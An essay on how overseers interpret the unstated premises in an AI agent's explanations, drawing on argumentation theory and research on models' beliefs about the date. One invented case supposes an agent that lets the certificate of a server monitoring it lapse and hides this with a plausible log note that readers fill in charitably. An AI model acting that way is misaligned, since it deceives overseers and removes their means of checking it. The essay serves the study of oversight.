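# Whose background knowledge should fill the gaps when humans interpret an AI's stated reasons

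## An explanation that is consistent but rests on a belief its reader does not hold

An AI system built on a language model can usually give reasons for what it does in ordinary language, and the people responsible for the system use those reasons to decide how far to trust it. The reasons are rarely complete. People who explain something leave out what they think the listener already shares. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) gives the example of a man who wears shorts "because he is in Malta", which explains nothing to a listener who does not know that Malta is warm. Such omissions do little harm between people, who believe much the same things about the world, but a language model's beliefs can differ from its reader's. The reader may then fill the gap with something the model does not hold, which can make a consistent explanation look faulty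 or a faulty one look sound.

In an invented case, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) is looking after a company's servers in December 2026. It finds a security certificate, the file a web browser uses to check that it has reached the genuine site, with an expiry date in March 2026. The agent doesn't renew it and writes in the log, "it is valid until March 2026, so no renewal is needed". An engineer reads the log that week. She is the overseer, the person who reads an AI's explanation to judge, predict or correct the AI.

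The note makes no sense to her because the certificate expired nine months ago. But today's date isn't in the note. It is an unstated premise, which is something the explanation needs but leaves out. A completion is the stated reasons plus one possible set of unstated premises, and at least three fit.

If we fill the gap with a stale date, the agent believes it is still December 2025. It thinks the certificate has three months left, so leaving it alone is sensible.

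In the automatic-renewal completion, the agent knows the date and believes that a scheduled job renews every certificate when it expires. March 2026 is only when the job took over. The present tense of "is valid" is slightly awkward on this reading, but people are no more careful when they write log entries.

In the hidden-motive completion, the agent's note is a cover. The agent knows the date and that no such job exists, and it wants the certificate to lapse and stay lapsed, perhaps because the server that uses it reports on the agent's activity.

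The log reads the same in all three cases, but they need very different repairs. An agent with a stale date needs a clock, and the engineer should look for other decisions that relied on the wrong year. A clock won't help an agent that wrongly believes the servers renew automatically; somebody has to correct that belief or install a renewal job. If the agent wants the lapse, better information will only make it more effective, and the engineer has good reason to withdraw its permissions and distrust the rest of its log.

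### Where a language model's beliefs come from

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers train it by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts the settings to improve its predictions. Nobody enters facts one by one. "Belief" here means a proposition, true or false, on which the model's answers and actions depend. The term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

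The training text has an end date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from September 2026, defines a "knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The models it compares have cutoffs from February 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to June 2026 (Claude Fable 5.1). The training text can run past this cutoff. For Haiku 4.5 it ends in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. An agent built on that model and used in December 2026 learned nothing in training about the last seventeen months, so a mistaken belief about the date would be quite ordinary. People have caught real models making this mistake.

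After this first training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning also gives the model beliefs. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked it for the year, and they gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and noted at which year its next word switched from "was" to "is" or "will". The year implied by the verbs came from the first training. Across 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned, it fell on average within ten months of the end of the training text. The year a model states when asked settled only in fine-tuning. When the team shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted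 by the same amount.

The third source is the prompt, the text the model receives in use, which often opens with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model that two other Claude models were suspended and returned in June and July 2026, and adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these prompts on his blog, describes a line in an earlier one that told the model Donald Trump was the current president. Without that line, the model denied this because its knowledge stopped too early and included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. The denial was wrong but reasonable given the information the model had.

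A company that builds its own agent cannot count on such help. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the updates Anthropic makes to the system prompts of its own apps do not reach customers who call the model directly from their software, so the company has to supply the date itself. Even then, the model may not use the date consistently. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the system prompt of a small model fine-tuned to use one, the model stated that year for 94.6% of the 351 years they tried, but the year implied by its verbs matched for only 1.7%. In other models, several of them much larger, the verbs matched for between 0.3% and 53.3% of the years, and the share did not rise steadily with size. The experiment did not test decisions about certificates, but it gives engineers reason not to assume that a model holds one belief about the date that they could discover by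 asking.

### Reasons written before the answer and after it

A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in a chain of thought that the answer can draw on, or justify the answer afterward, in a post-hoc explanation. The agent's line about March 2026 is part of a chain of thought if the agent wrote it while working out what to do, and post-hoc if the agent wrote it when the engineer asked why it had done nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that reason in a chain of thought before answering became mainstream during 2025.

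A chain of thought need not be the better guide to what the model did, even though it comes first. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the final answers of five small models from their internal activity just before the reasoning began. On most of the yes-or-no tasks, they succeeded almost perfectly. Replacing the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. The predictions were much less accurate on logic puzzles, where writing out the steps improved the models' accuracy most. So a chain of thought seems to help produce the answer when a question needs working out, but on easy questions, such as whether to renew a certificate, it may only accompany an answer that is already fixed.

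### Faithful, plausible and predictive explanations

Researchers judge explanations by several standards, and the certificate note scores differently on each.

An explanation is plausible if people find it factually correct and coherent, so plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Plausible to Actionable* that evaluations tend to ignore this, even though a layman may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms in which a doctor spots the flaw. Similarly, the engineer finds the certificate note absurd, but a colleague who skims the log without thinking about the date may well accept it.

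An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, regardless of the reader's opinion. Under the stale-date completion, the note is faithful because the agent did compare the expiry date with what it believed was today's date and concluded that it had time. Under the hidden-motive completion, the same note is unfaithful. Faithfulness is also much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and researchers must rely on indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

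An explanation is predictive if it helps a reader foresee the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, test this with counterfactual questions, which are related to the original question. Their measure, simulation precision, is the share of those questions on which the reader's prediction, made from the explanation, matches the model's answer. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was true and coherent, yet it would mislead a reader about the model's other answers. Across their examples, the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and its simulation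 precision was close to zero. Having the model give its reasons before its answer did not help much. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's chains of thought reached a precision of 81.1%, and its post-hoc explanations reached 83.9%.

Two counterfactual questions are enough to distinguish the certificate completions. Suppose the agent finds two more expired certificates, one that expired in March 2025 and one in April 2026, both on servers unrelated to monitoring it. The engineer, who fills the gap with her own knowledge of the date, thinks the agent doesn't take into account whether an expiry date has passed, and predicts that it will renew neither.

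| What the agent believes or wants | Renews the March 2025 certificate? | Renews the April 2026 certificate? | Engineer's simulation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is still December 2025 | Yes | No | 50% |
| Renewal is automatic | No | No | 100% |
| The monitoring server's certificate should lapse | Yes | Yes | 0% |

Her perfect score in the middle row is luck, because she predicts the agent's behaviour correctly but misunderstands the reason for it. (An agent with something to hide might also leave the other certificates alone, to keep its story consistent.) The top row matters more because the note there is faithful and still misleads her on half the questions. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the general point that an explanation can accurately describe how a system reached its output while people read into it beliefs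 and aims that the system does not have. They therefore ask that the causal account also match how readers will interpret it.

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives an example similar to the certificate. Debris on a self-driving car's camera makes it misread a speed limit sign, so it drives at 50 km/h where the limit is 20, and it crashes. The car was following a sound rule, to stay at or below the limit, but someone who hears only that it broke the limit may suppose that it disregards limits. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that when an explanation leaves out a component such as how the system represented its surroundings, readers are liable to guess it, and guess wrongly.

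Prediction can also serve as a test of faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict the answers of 18 language models with and without their explanations, on 7,000 pairs of questions. They report the gain as a share of the gain that was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carry some information about how they decide, although between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues deliberately kept the questions in each pair similar. They reasoned that with less similar questions, a predictor would have to guess what the model knows about the world as well as apply its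 stated reasons. This is a sound way to isolate the stated reasons, but we can learn little from their scores about cases like the certificate, where the right prediction depends mostly on the missing belief.

### Three faults that look alike

An explanation may look wrong from outside because the agent sincerely acted on a false belief, gave a reason that was not its real one, or made a bad inference. The stale date and the imagined renewal job are false beliefs, and the agent with the hidden motive gave a reason that was not its real one. An example of a bad inference would be an agent that knows it is December 2026, expects no automatic renewal, and wants the site to work, but fails to compare the two dates. That agent needs a better underlying model, or a line of ordinary code to compare the dates, because new facts would not help it.

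A model can give a reason that doesn't explain its choice without trying to deceive anyone. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. A preference for sparing the women could explain both choices, but the stated principle cannot. Yet when Mayne and colleagues looked at which details went with misleading explanations across their data, they found mostly trouble putting the relevant considerations into words, and little sign of an attempt to conceal bias.

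An overseer can rarely tell from the text alone which fault she is looking at. Cox and colleagues sort reasoning by whether all its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. The certificate note's stated premise is true, since the certificate does expire in March 2026, but in December 2026 its conclusion does not follow, so the note is a bad inference. If she adds the premise that it is still 2025, the conclusion follows, but from a false premise. The classification therefore depends on which unstated premise she supplies. A false premise also does not show that the model believed it. Cox and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a wrong answer about sport, and it supported that answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They knew the premise was invented because they had pushed the model themselves, but an engineer reading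 a log has no such information.

Readers can misjudge the belief behind an explanation even in simple arithmetic. Kunz and Kuhlmann imagine someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 and explains that "It is 11 because 0.5+0.5=1 and 1+10=11", which might convince a listener who doesn't know that multiplication comes before addition. The obvious assumption is that the speaker doesn't know the rule either and made an honest mistake, but that doesn't explain the answer. Someone who ignores the rule and works from left to right gets 10 (the correct result is 5.5). To reach 11, the speaker must also have added 10 instead of multiplying by it.

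The overseer's verdict therefore depends on who supplies the missing premise. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they had to tell their human judges whose knowledge to use. There are three candidate rules. Under the reader's-knowledge rule, the engineer fills the gap with what she knows, including that it is December 2026. Under the model's-knowledge rule, she fills it with what the agent believes, true or false, if she can find that out. Under the standard-reader rule, she fills it with what a defined, reasonable reader in the situation would know, regardless of what she or the agent thinks. That reader might be a competent administrator who knows today's date and how the company renews its certificates.

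## What an unstated premise is and how interpreters choose one

Each of the three rules specifies whose knowledge the engineer should draw on, but she still has to decide which of that person's or model's beliefs belongs in the gap. Philosophers have worked on this problem since Aristotle, almost always with human speakers in mind. They call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme.

Aristotle gives the example of an athlete named Doreius. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only mention that he won at the Olympics. Everybody knows that Olympic victors receive crowns, so the hearers add that premise themselves. Hitchcock points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that Aristotle thought such omissions common but did not define the enthymeme by them. The Stoics did, calling it an incomplete syllogism. A syllogism is an argument whose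 conclusion follows necessarily from its premises. European logic textbooks adopted the Stoic definition of the enthymeme.

Scholars still disagree about what Aristotle meant by "enthymeme". According to Walton and Macagno (2009), a minority that runs from Sir William Hamilton to Myles Burnyeat takes it to mean plausible reasoning from a generalisation that has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle’s Rhetoric* notes that he counted some deductively invalid arguments from signs as enthymemes. The dispute matters for the certificate note because the agent may work by rules of thumb. If it does, no single premise turns its note into a proof, and an engineer who insists on finding one will credit the agent with a more definite belief than it holds.

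Aristotle's explanation also works only where speaker and hearer know the same things. In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced an AI tool that predicts whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months. For each assessment, caseworkers saw a list of ten factors, such as the length of the person's unemployment and their city of residence, but not how each factor affected the prediction. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) quotes a caseworker who said it was sometimes impossible to understand what had tipped the scale. The caseworkers had the stated reasons but did not know enough about the tool to supply the missing premises.

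### Why logic cannot single out the premise

Let S stand for the stated reasons, C for the conclusion and P for the unstated premise. P fills the gap if S and P together entail C, meaning that C is true in every possible situation where S and P are both true. In the agent's note, S is "this certificate is valid until March 2026" and C is "no renewal is needed", and many different premises would fill this gap.

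| Candidate for P | Is it true in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| If this certificate is valid until March 2026, it needs no renewal. | Only if renewal really is unnecessary |
| It is not yet March 2026, and no certificate needs renewal before the month in which it expires. | No |
| A scheduled job renews every certificate at its expiry date, and those certificates need no other renewal. | Only if the job exists |
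| Nothing with an expiry date ever needs renewal. | No |

The top row is "if S then C". Logicians call it the weakest candidate because every other premise that would complete the argument entails it. Any premise that entails it would also complete the argument, however sweeping that premise is. Most writers add that P should not entail C on its own, a requirement that Burke (1985) calls preservation in *Unstated Premises*. This rules out "no certificate ever needs renewal", which would yield the conclusion whatever the expiry date. But Burke shows that infinitely many candidates remain.

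Even a nonsensical argument can be made valid by adding a premise. *Enthymematic Arguments* (Hitchcock, 1985) gives the example "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia", which becomes valid if we add the premise that if two plus two equals four, then Ulan Bator is the capital. So the engineer learns nothing about the quality of the agent's reasoning merely by finding a premise that completes it.

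Some textbooks on critical thinking teach a stricter check called the negative test, in which the student negates a candidate premise and sees whether the opposite conclusion now follows. Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, expresses the full version as four conditions:

1. S and P together entail C.
2. P alone does not entail C.
3. S and not-P together entail not-C.
4. Not-P alone does not entail not-C.

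Miller proved that, except in extreme cases, more than one premise satisfies all four conditions. Under his construction, some of these premises are absurd. For example, P could be "either S and C are both true, or they are both false and it rained in Lisbon yesterday". The rain is irrelevant, and any other irrelevant statement would also work. When S is true, P is true exactly when C is, so conditions 1 and 3 hold. Condition 2 holds because P would also be true if S and C were both false and it had rained. Condition 4 holds because P is false when S is false and C is true.

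One remedy is to choose the most plausible candidate, as the philosopher Robert Ennis recommended. Burke objects that a claim can never be more plausible than something it entails, at least once we have noticed the entailment. Every candidate entails "if S then C", so no candidate can be more plausible than that conditional. But the engineer learns from it only that the agent moved from S to C, which she had already read in the log.

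The table also omits the hidden motive. If we add that the agent wants the certificate to lapse, it still doesn't follow that no renewal is needed. So an engineer who considers only premises that make the argument valid will never consider that the agent might not believe its own note.

### Assumptions that the arguer used and assumptions that the argument needs

Burke advises anyone looking for an unstated premise to decide first what they want it for. They may want to know which argument the speaker intended, or whether the stated reasons could support a good argument, regardless of who makes it. Burke credits Ennis with separating the two tasks. A used assumption is an unstated reason the person actually relied on, consciously or not. A needed assumption is one the argument requires to be good.

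Ennis treated the claim that a speaker used an assumption as an explanatory hypothesis. The interpreter should attribute whatever best explains the details of what the speaker said, given what the interpreter knows about the speaker and the situation. On this approach, the note's present tense is weak evidence for the stale date. The engineer can look for more evidence in the rest of the log. She can also consider a hidden motive, since a wish to mislead might explain the wording.

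If she instead looks for a needed assumption, she asks what would have to be true for leaving the certificate alone to be right. The best candidate is a renewal job. Suppose the agent has a stale date, but she checks the server and finds that it happens to have such a job. The decision was harmless, but if she stops there, she won't learn that the agent didn't know about the job and will make the same mistake on a server without one. The needed assumption helps her judge this decision, but to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, she has to know which assumption it used.

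### The logical minimum and the pragmatic optimum

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion meant to resolve a difference of opinion. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) discusses their example of somebody who says "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman". The logical minimum is the conditional "if Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy". They prefer the pragmatic optimum, "real women are nosy", because they assume that speakers do not waste words, and the minimum adds nothing. Anyone who offers the argument already thinks that the conclusion follows. The optimum also gives listeners a claim they can dispute.

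*Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* defends keeping both the minimum and the optimum, with the optimum supporting the minimum. Tony says that Max can fly because Max is a bat and bats can fly. Bob replies that Max has torn wings. If "bats can fly" is the only premise besides "Max is a bat", Bob seems to have refuted it, which is absurd. If the argument also contains the link "if Max is a bat, Max can fly", Bob can reject the link and still accept that bats can fly.

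The certificate note needs the same treatment. Its pragmatic optimum is something like "a certificate needs no renewal before its expiry date". The engineer agrees with that premise but rejects its application to a certificate that expired nine months ago. If she confused the premise with its application, she would conclude that the agent has a bad policy on certificates and would try to change the policy, when only the date is wrong.

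Adding premises can hide a bad inference. In another example from van Eemeren and Grootendorst, a father hears that a caller will ring again next year and concludes that the call must be important, because "Important matters take their time". This is a fallacy, since unimportant matters can take their time too. But an analyst who adds the premise "if important matters take their time, then this is important" makes the father's reasoning valid. An overseer who always completes an AI's explanations this way will never catch it in a bad inference.

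### A rule of inference in place of a premise

Hitchcock came to believe that most searches for an unstated premise are for something that was never there. In *Enthymematic Arguments* he recalls telling himself that a house in a nearby city would be easy to find because it was just off the main road. He had no sense of leaving anything out, and he couldn't have been relying on an audience to fill the gap, since he was talking to himself. In *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?*, Hitchcock (1998) doubts that people leave out premises as often as the traditional account requires. They would have to do so very often, because the conclusion followed logically in only 6% of the arguments he sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from radio phone-ins.

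He proposes instead that a conclusion can follow by a rule about the subject matter, as well as by logic. Someone who reasons "today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday" is following a rule about weekdays. That rule isn't a premise of the argument, just as the rules of chess aren't moves in a game. To state the rule behind an argument, we replace the argument's particulars with variables, which gives, for example, "x has won at the Olympics, so x has won a crowned contest". The conclusion follows if this pattern has no counterexamples and would have none if other people had won.

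The interpreter still has to choose how general the rule is. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. A critic could generalise this to "anything no more dangerous than something legal should be legal" and object with an example about seat belts and hang-gliding. It seems fairer to restrict the rule to recreational drugs, but the restriction comes from the critic's sense of what the speaker meant.

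Sometimes the restriction comes from the situation. Ennis was in a car looking for the road to Detroit airport when he said, "The sign says 'Chicago', so we should turn right there." Following signs to Chicago is generally a poor way to reach Detroit, but it worked here because both people in the car knew which road they were on and which one they wanted. Hitchcock accepts that such facts are implicit premises, which limit where the rule applies.

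In the certificate note, the agent's rule might be to leave a certificate alone until it expires, and today's date likewise determines which certificates the rule covers. On Hitchcock's account, the agent need not have represented the rule as a belief, so if the engineer asks for the missing premise, the agent may compose its answer on the spot. That would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that models named one year but chose verbs that implied another.

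With some simpler systems, nobody has to guess the rule. Berman worked with generalised linear models, which predict by adding up weighted factors, so a developer can see how much each factor counts and in which direction. His method generates short explanations that leave out a premise but still lead the reader to inferences that match the model's reasoning. Results from a workshop with orthopaedic surgeons indicated that they could interpret such explanations correctly. A language model has no comparable table of weights where the engineer could look up how it treats expired certificates.

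### Charity and humanity

When interpreters cannot inspect a speaker's reasoning, they need a policy for attributing beliefs. The best known is the principle of charity, which the philosopher Neil Wilson named in the late 1950s. Wilson imagined a man who makes five statements about somebody called Caesar. Four of them, including that Caesar conquered Gaul and crossed the Rubicon, are true of Julius Caesar, but the fifth, that Caesar married Boadicea, is not. Wilson advised taking the name to refer to whoever makes the most statements true, so the man means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

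W. V. O. Quine applied charity to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He thought that if a translation has speakers of an unfamiliar language asserting obvious absurdities, the translation is probably wrong. Donald Davidson extended the idea to all understanding of other people. He argued that we cannot observe what people believe separately from what they mean, so to work out either, we have to assume that they are mostly right by our own standards.

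Charity can mean looking for true beliefs or for rational ones, and the engineer's choice affects what she finds. Suppose she interprets the agent so that as many of its beliefs as possible are true, and has not yet checked the server for scheduled jobs. She will settle on automatic renewal, because the agent then knows the date, knows about the job and draws the right conclusion, whereas a stale date would give it a false belief. So she files the note as correct and misses the stale date. Even if she checks and finds no job, automatic renewal still gives the agent fewer false beliefs, because an agent that is wrong about the year is also wrong about the age of every file on the server.

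If she looks for rational beliefs instead, the two completions fit equally well, since the agent reasons well in both. Even an agent with the hidden motive, which wants a certificate to lapse and says something reassuring while it lapses, is behaving quite rationally.

Richard Grandy proposed a different policy, the principle of humanity, in 1973. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute to a speaker the beliefs she would have had in his place, including the mistakes. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man in front of him is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter who only maximises truth will take Paul to be right about the man in the garden. Grandy thought this perverse, because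 Paul has no way of knowing about that man and has good reason to mistake the other man's water for a martini.

The stale date is a mistake of Paul's kind, and the principle of humanity would lead the engineer to it if she knew the agent's circumstances. She has to ask when its training text ended, whether its prompt contained the date and whether it had checked the server's clock. If none of these supplied the right year, she would have got it wrong too in the agent's position. If she pictures the agent sitting beside her in December 2026, she will again assume it has her date.

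Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter also assumes that the agent would respond to its circumstances as she would. A person back from a year on a desert island knows that a year has passed. The engineer cannot assume that a model similarly allows for the time since its training, so she needs evidence about how models behave as well as about what information this one had.

Defenders of charity reply that the principle applies to the whole pattern of a speaker's beliefs, not to each statement separately, so an interpreter should accept a single error that makes sense of the rest. Davidson allowed for what he called explicable error. In his example, a companion calls a passing ketch a yawl. He may have misjudged the position of its mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. Which is more likely depends on his eyesight, his view of the boat and what he says about other boats.

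The engineer can find the stale date by applying this version of charity to the whole log. Suppose the agent has also called a ten-month-old backup "last night's" and described a conference from the previous spring as upcoming. One wrong belief about the date then explains three odd entries, whereas the imagined renewal job explains only one. Charity therefore works better the more she has to read, and it gives her little protection when she has only a single note. She also has to know which errors a language model might understandably make, as the principle of humanity required.

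### Common ground and accommodation

The principles of charity and humanity guide a reader working out what a speaker believes. Speakers also normally leave out what belongs to the common ground, an idea the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed in the 1970s. A proposition is in the common ground when the parties to a conversation take it for granted and each assumes the others do too. Stalnaker allowed that people can be wrong about what others take for granted, and he called a context defective when the parties presuppose different things.

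A stale date makes the context defective without either party noticing. The agent believes it is December 2025 and the engineer knows it is December 2026, but neither has a reason to mention the date because each assumes everybody knows it. The log would be much more likely to include a premise that one of them doubted.

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose that an AI system should keep a record of what its user probably knows and explain the part of its reasoning that she probably does not share. Their example is a household robot that puts a birthday cake outside on the patio. The owner knows that the cake must stay cool, so that explanation would not help her. She may not know that it is too big for the fridge or that the patio is cool today, or she may simply think that cakes do not belong outdoors. The robot uses its record of earlier conversations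 to guess which of these to address. (Spillner and colleagues use "common ground" for whatever both parties happen to believe, whether or not either realises that the other believes it, so their term covers more than Stalnaker's.)

Their proposal suits the robot they model, which reasons from an explicit list of facts and rules. The robot can check whether the owner is likely to share each item on the list. But it will still leave out any item it wrongly marks as shared, and today's date would be among the first items any system marked as shared.

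Listeners often fill a gap without noticing. If a colleague apologises for being late because she had to drive her sister to the airport, listeners who didn't know she had a sister accept that she does without objecting. David Lewis called this accommodation in 1979. When somebody says something that requires a presupposition, the others begin to take that presupposition for granted, within limits, unless someone objects.

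The engineer will accommodate some completions of the certificate note much more readily than others. She can accept without question that the server has a renewal job, since servers often do and the agent works with this one every day, but not that it is 2025, because she knows it isn't. Accommodation therefore draws her towards the same completion as truth-maximising charity, but with less thought, because she may not realise that she has supplied a premise.

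An agent with something to hide could exploit this without writing anything false about a renewal job. It would only have to leave a gap that a busy reader would fill by assuming such a job exists. Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, study how speakers use unstated premises strategically, and connect what a speaker takes for granted with the straw man fallacy, in which a critic attacks a position the opponent does not hold. The engineer could commit that fallacy by supplying a premise the agent never relied on and then faulting the agent for it.

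### The search for shared knowledge

If an explanation fails because the common ground is too small, the explainer can look for something else the listener already accepts and build from there. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that this search can fail even when both parties are honest and communicate perfectly. They represent the explainer's knowledge as a network of N concepts. The listener shares K of them, not including the one that needs explaining. At each step the explainer brings up another concept, and the explanation succeeds when the listener recognises one.

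In the easiest case every concept is linked to every other, so the explainer can move anywhere in the network at any time. The expected number of attempts is then

N ÷ (K + 1)

If there are 300 concepts and the listener shares 10 of them, this comes to about 27 attempts. If she shares only one, it comes to about 150. The search takes longer when the total number of concepts grows and the number she shares stays the same, which is why Truong and colleagues expect more knowledgeable systems to be harder to understand.

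Every attempt also takes time, and neither party knows K. Each failure lowers their estimate of how much they share. If they begin by treating every possible value of K as equally likely, one failure reduces the expected benefit of the next attempt from half of the full benefit to about a third. Once the expected benefit no longer justifies the time another attempt would take, the rational decision is to stop, even though they may share a concept they haven't found. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will then have to trust the system or do without its answer, and they worry that language models will win that trust with compelling but spurious explanations.

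Several of Truong and colleagues' assumptions make explanation easier than it is in life. The listener accepts any chain of links, however long, and their network of concepts is much denser than real ones. They reasonably infer that explanation is harder in practice. But their explainer also chooses concepts blindly. A person would ask the listener what she already knows, and a system like the one Spillner and colleagues propose would consult its record. Either could shorten the search a great deal. In their easiest case, a patient explainer always succeeds eventually as long as K is at least one, so the limit is how much time the parties are willing to spend.

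In the certificate case, the most important assumption is that both parties can tell when they have reached common ground. The agent and the engineer could agree that the certificate expires in March 2026 and that nobody needs to renew a certificate early. They might well stop there, both satisfied that they had found common ground, while one of them still thought it was 2025.

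## Where AI models' background beliefs differ from people's

### Stale dates and superseded facts

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Google's Gemini 3 openly disagreed about what year it was. Karpathy had access to the model a day before its release, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. It accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting, then apologised once it could look up the date. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its description of "a massive case of temporal shock".

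If it had been 2024, as Gemini 3 believed, a user who kept insisting that it was 2025 would probably have been trying to mislead it. Someone who read only the accusation, without knowing about that belief, might conclude that Gemini 3 was hostile to its user or could not weigh evidence.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the starting belief. Suppose a user in 2025 shows the model news articles from that year half the time, and a user in 2024 forges such articles 1% of the time. A model that starts by giving 2025 a chance of one in a thousand will, after seeing the articles, give it a chance of

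(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 5%

and will go on suspecting a forgery. A model that starts at 90% ends at 99.8%. Both apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and neither makes a bad inference. The first model's starting belief is hard to defend, though. Developers release every model after its training text ends and people use it for months or years after that, so a model ought to expect the date to be later than its training suggests.

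Gemini 3 could also act on its outdated belief about the date without disputing the date with the user. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a newsletter writer asking it to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. In its chain of thought, the model decided to "treat this as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", then edited for flow and clarity. If it had reported only those edits, the writer would have assumed that it had read the piece as factual and would not have known that it had little reason to question the facts.

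Fine-tuning seems to make models name the year more consistently and with higher probability. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a small open model with ten differently worded requests. Before fine-tuning, it named different years and gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After fine-tuning, it named 2023 every time, with a probability of 60%.

The engineer cannot easily work out the year from what else the model knows. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two ways of inferring it from a model's factual knowledge, and neither gave a clear answer. By editing the models' internal settings directly, they could change the year a model stated or the year its verbs implied, but no single edit changed both.

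### Mistaken facts and mistaken ideas about what the model knows

A model's estimate of its own knowledge can be wrong. This matters to investors who backtest, which means testing a forecasting method on past years to see whether it would have made money. Suppose a model predicts a company's 2023 sales and gives rising demand as the reason. The investor will assume the prediction was based on evidence available at the time. If it instead came from sales figures in the model's training text, the stated reason omits the main basis for the prediction, and the method will do much worse on years the training text doesn't cover.

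Asking a model whether it remembers something may not settle whether it does. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares what models know with what they claim to know, in GPT-5, three other large models and several smaller ones. The models answer factual questions, on which guessing would succeed about 27% of the time. A separate task, with a sample of 2,226, records how often they claim to know the fact. A model that answers well but seldom claims knowledge is under-reporting what it knows, and one that claims more than it gets right is overclaiming. Under-reporting should worry an investor more, because the model's forecasts may draw on memories it denies having. Overclaiming is worse for an engineer, since the model will state a false fact as readily as a true one.

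The best current models recall a great deal correctly, even in specialised subjects. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They gave the problems to five AI agents, once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
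|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the research literature, so the small differences between the columns suggest that the models have memorised much of it. (GLM 5.3 did better without search largely because, with search, it made an early sign error that spoiled a whole set of linked problems.)

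Some of the remaining mistakes look like false beliefs. Both with and without search, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the wrong convergence rate for an infinite series, and GLM 5.3 claimed that two problems were equivalent when they were not. A calculation slip would be less likely to recur in the same place, although two attempts are not many to judge from. A physicist who reads the series solution and assumes the correct rate will find that the later steps don't fit, and may blame the algebra. A reader from another field may not know the rate and may accept the whole solution.

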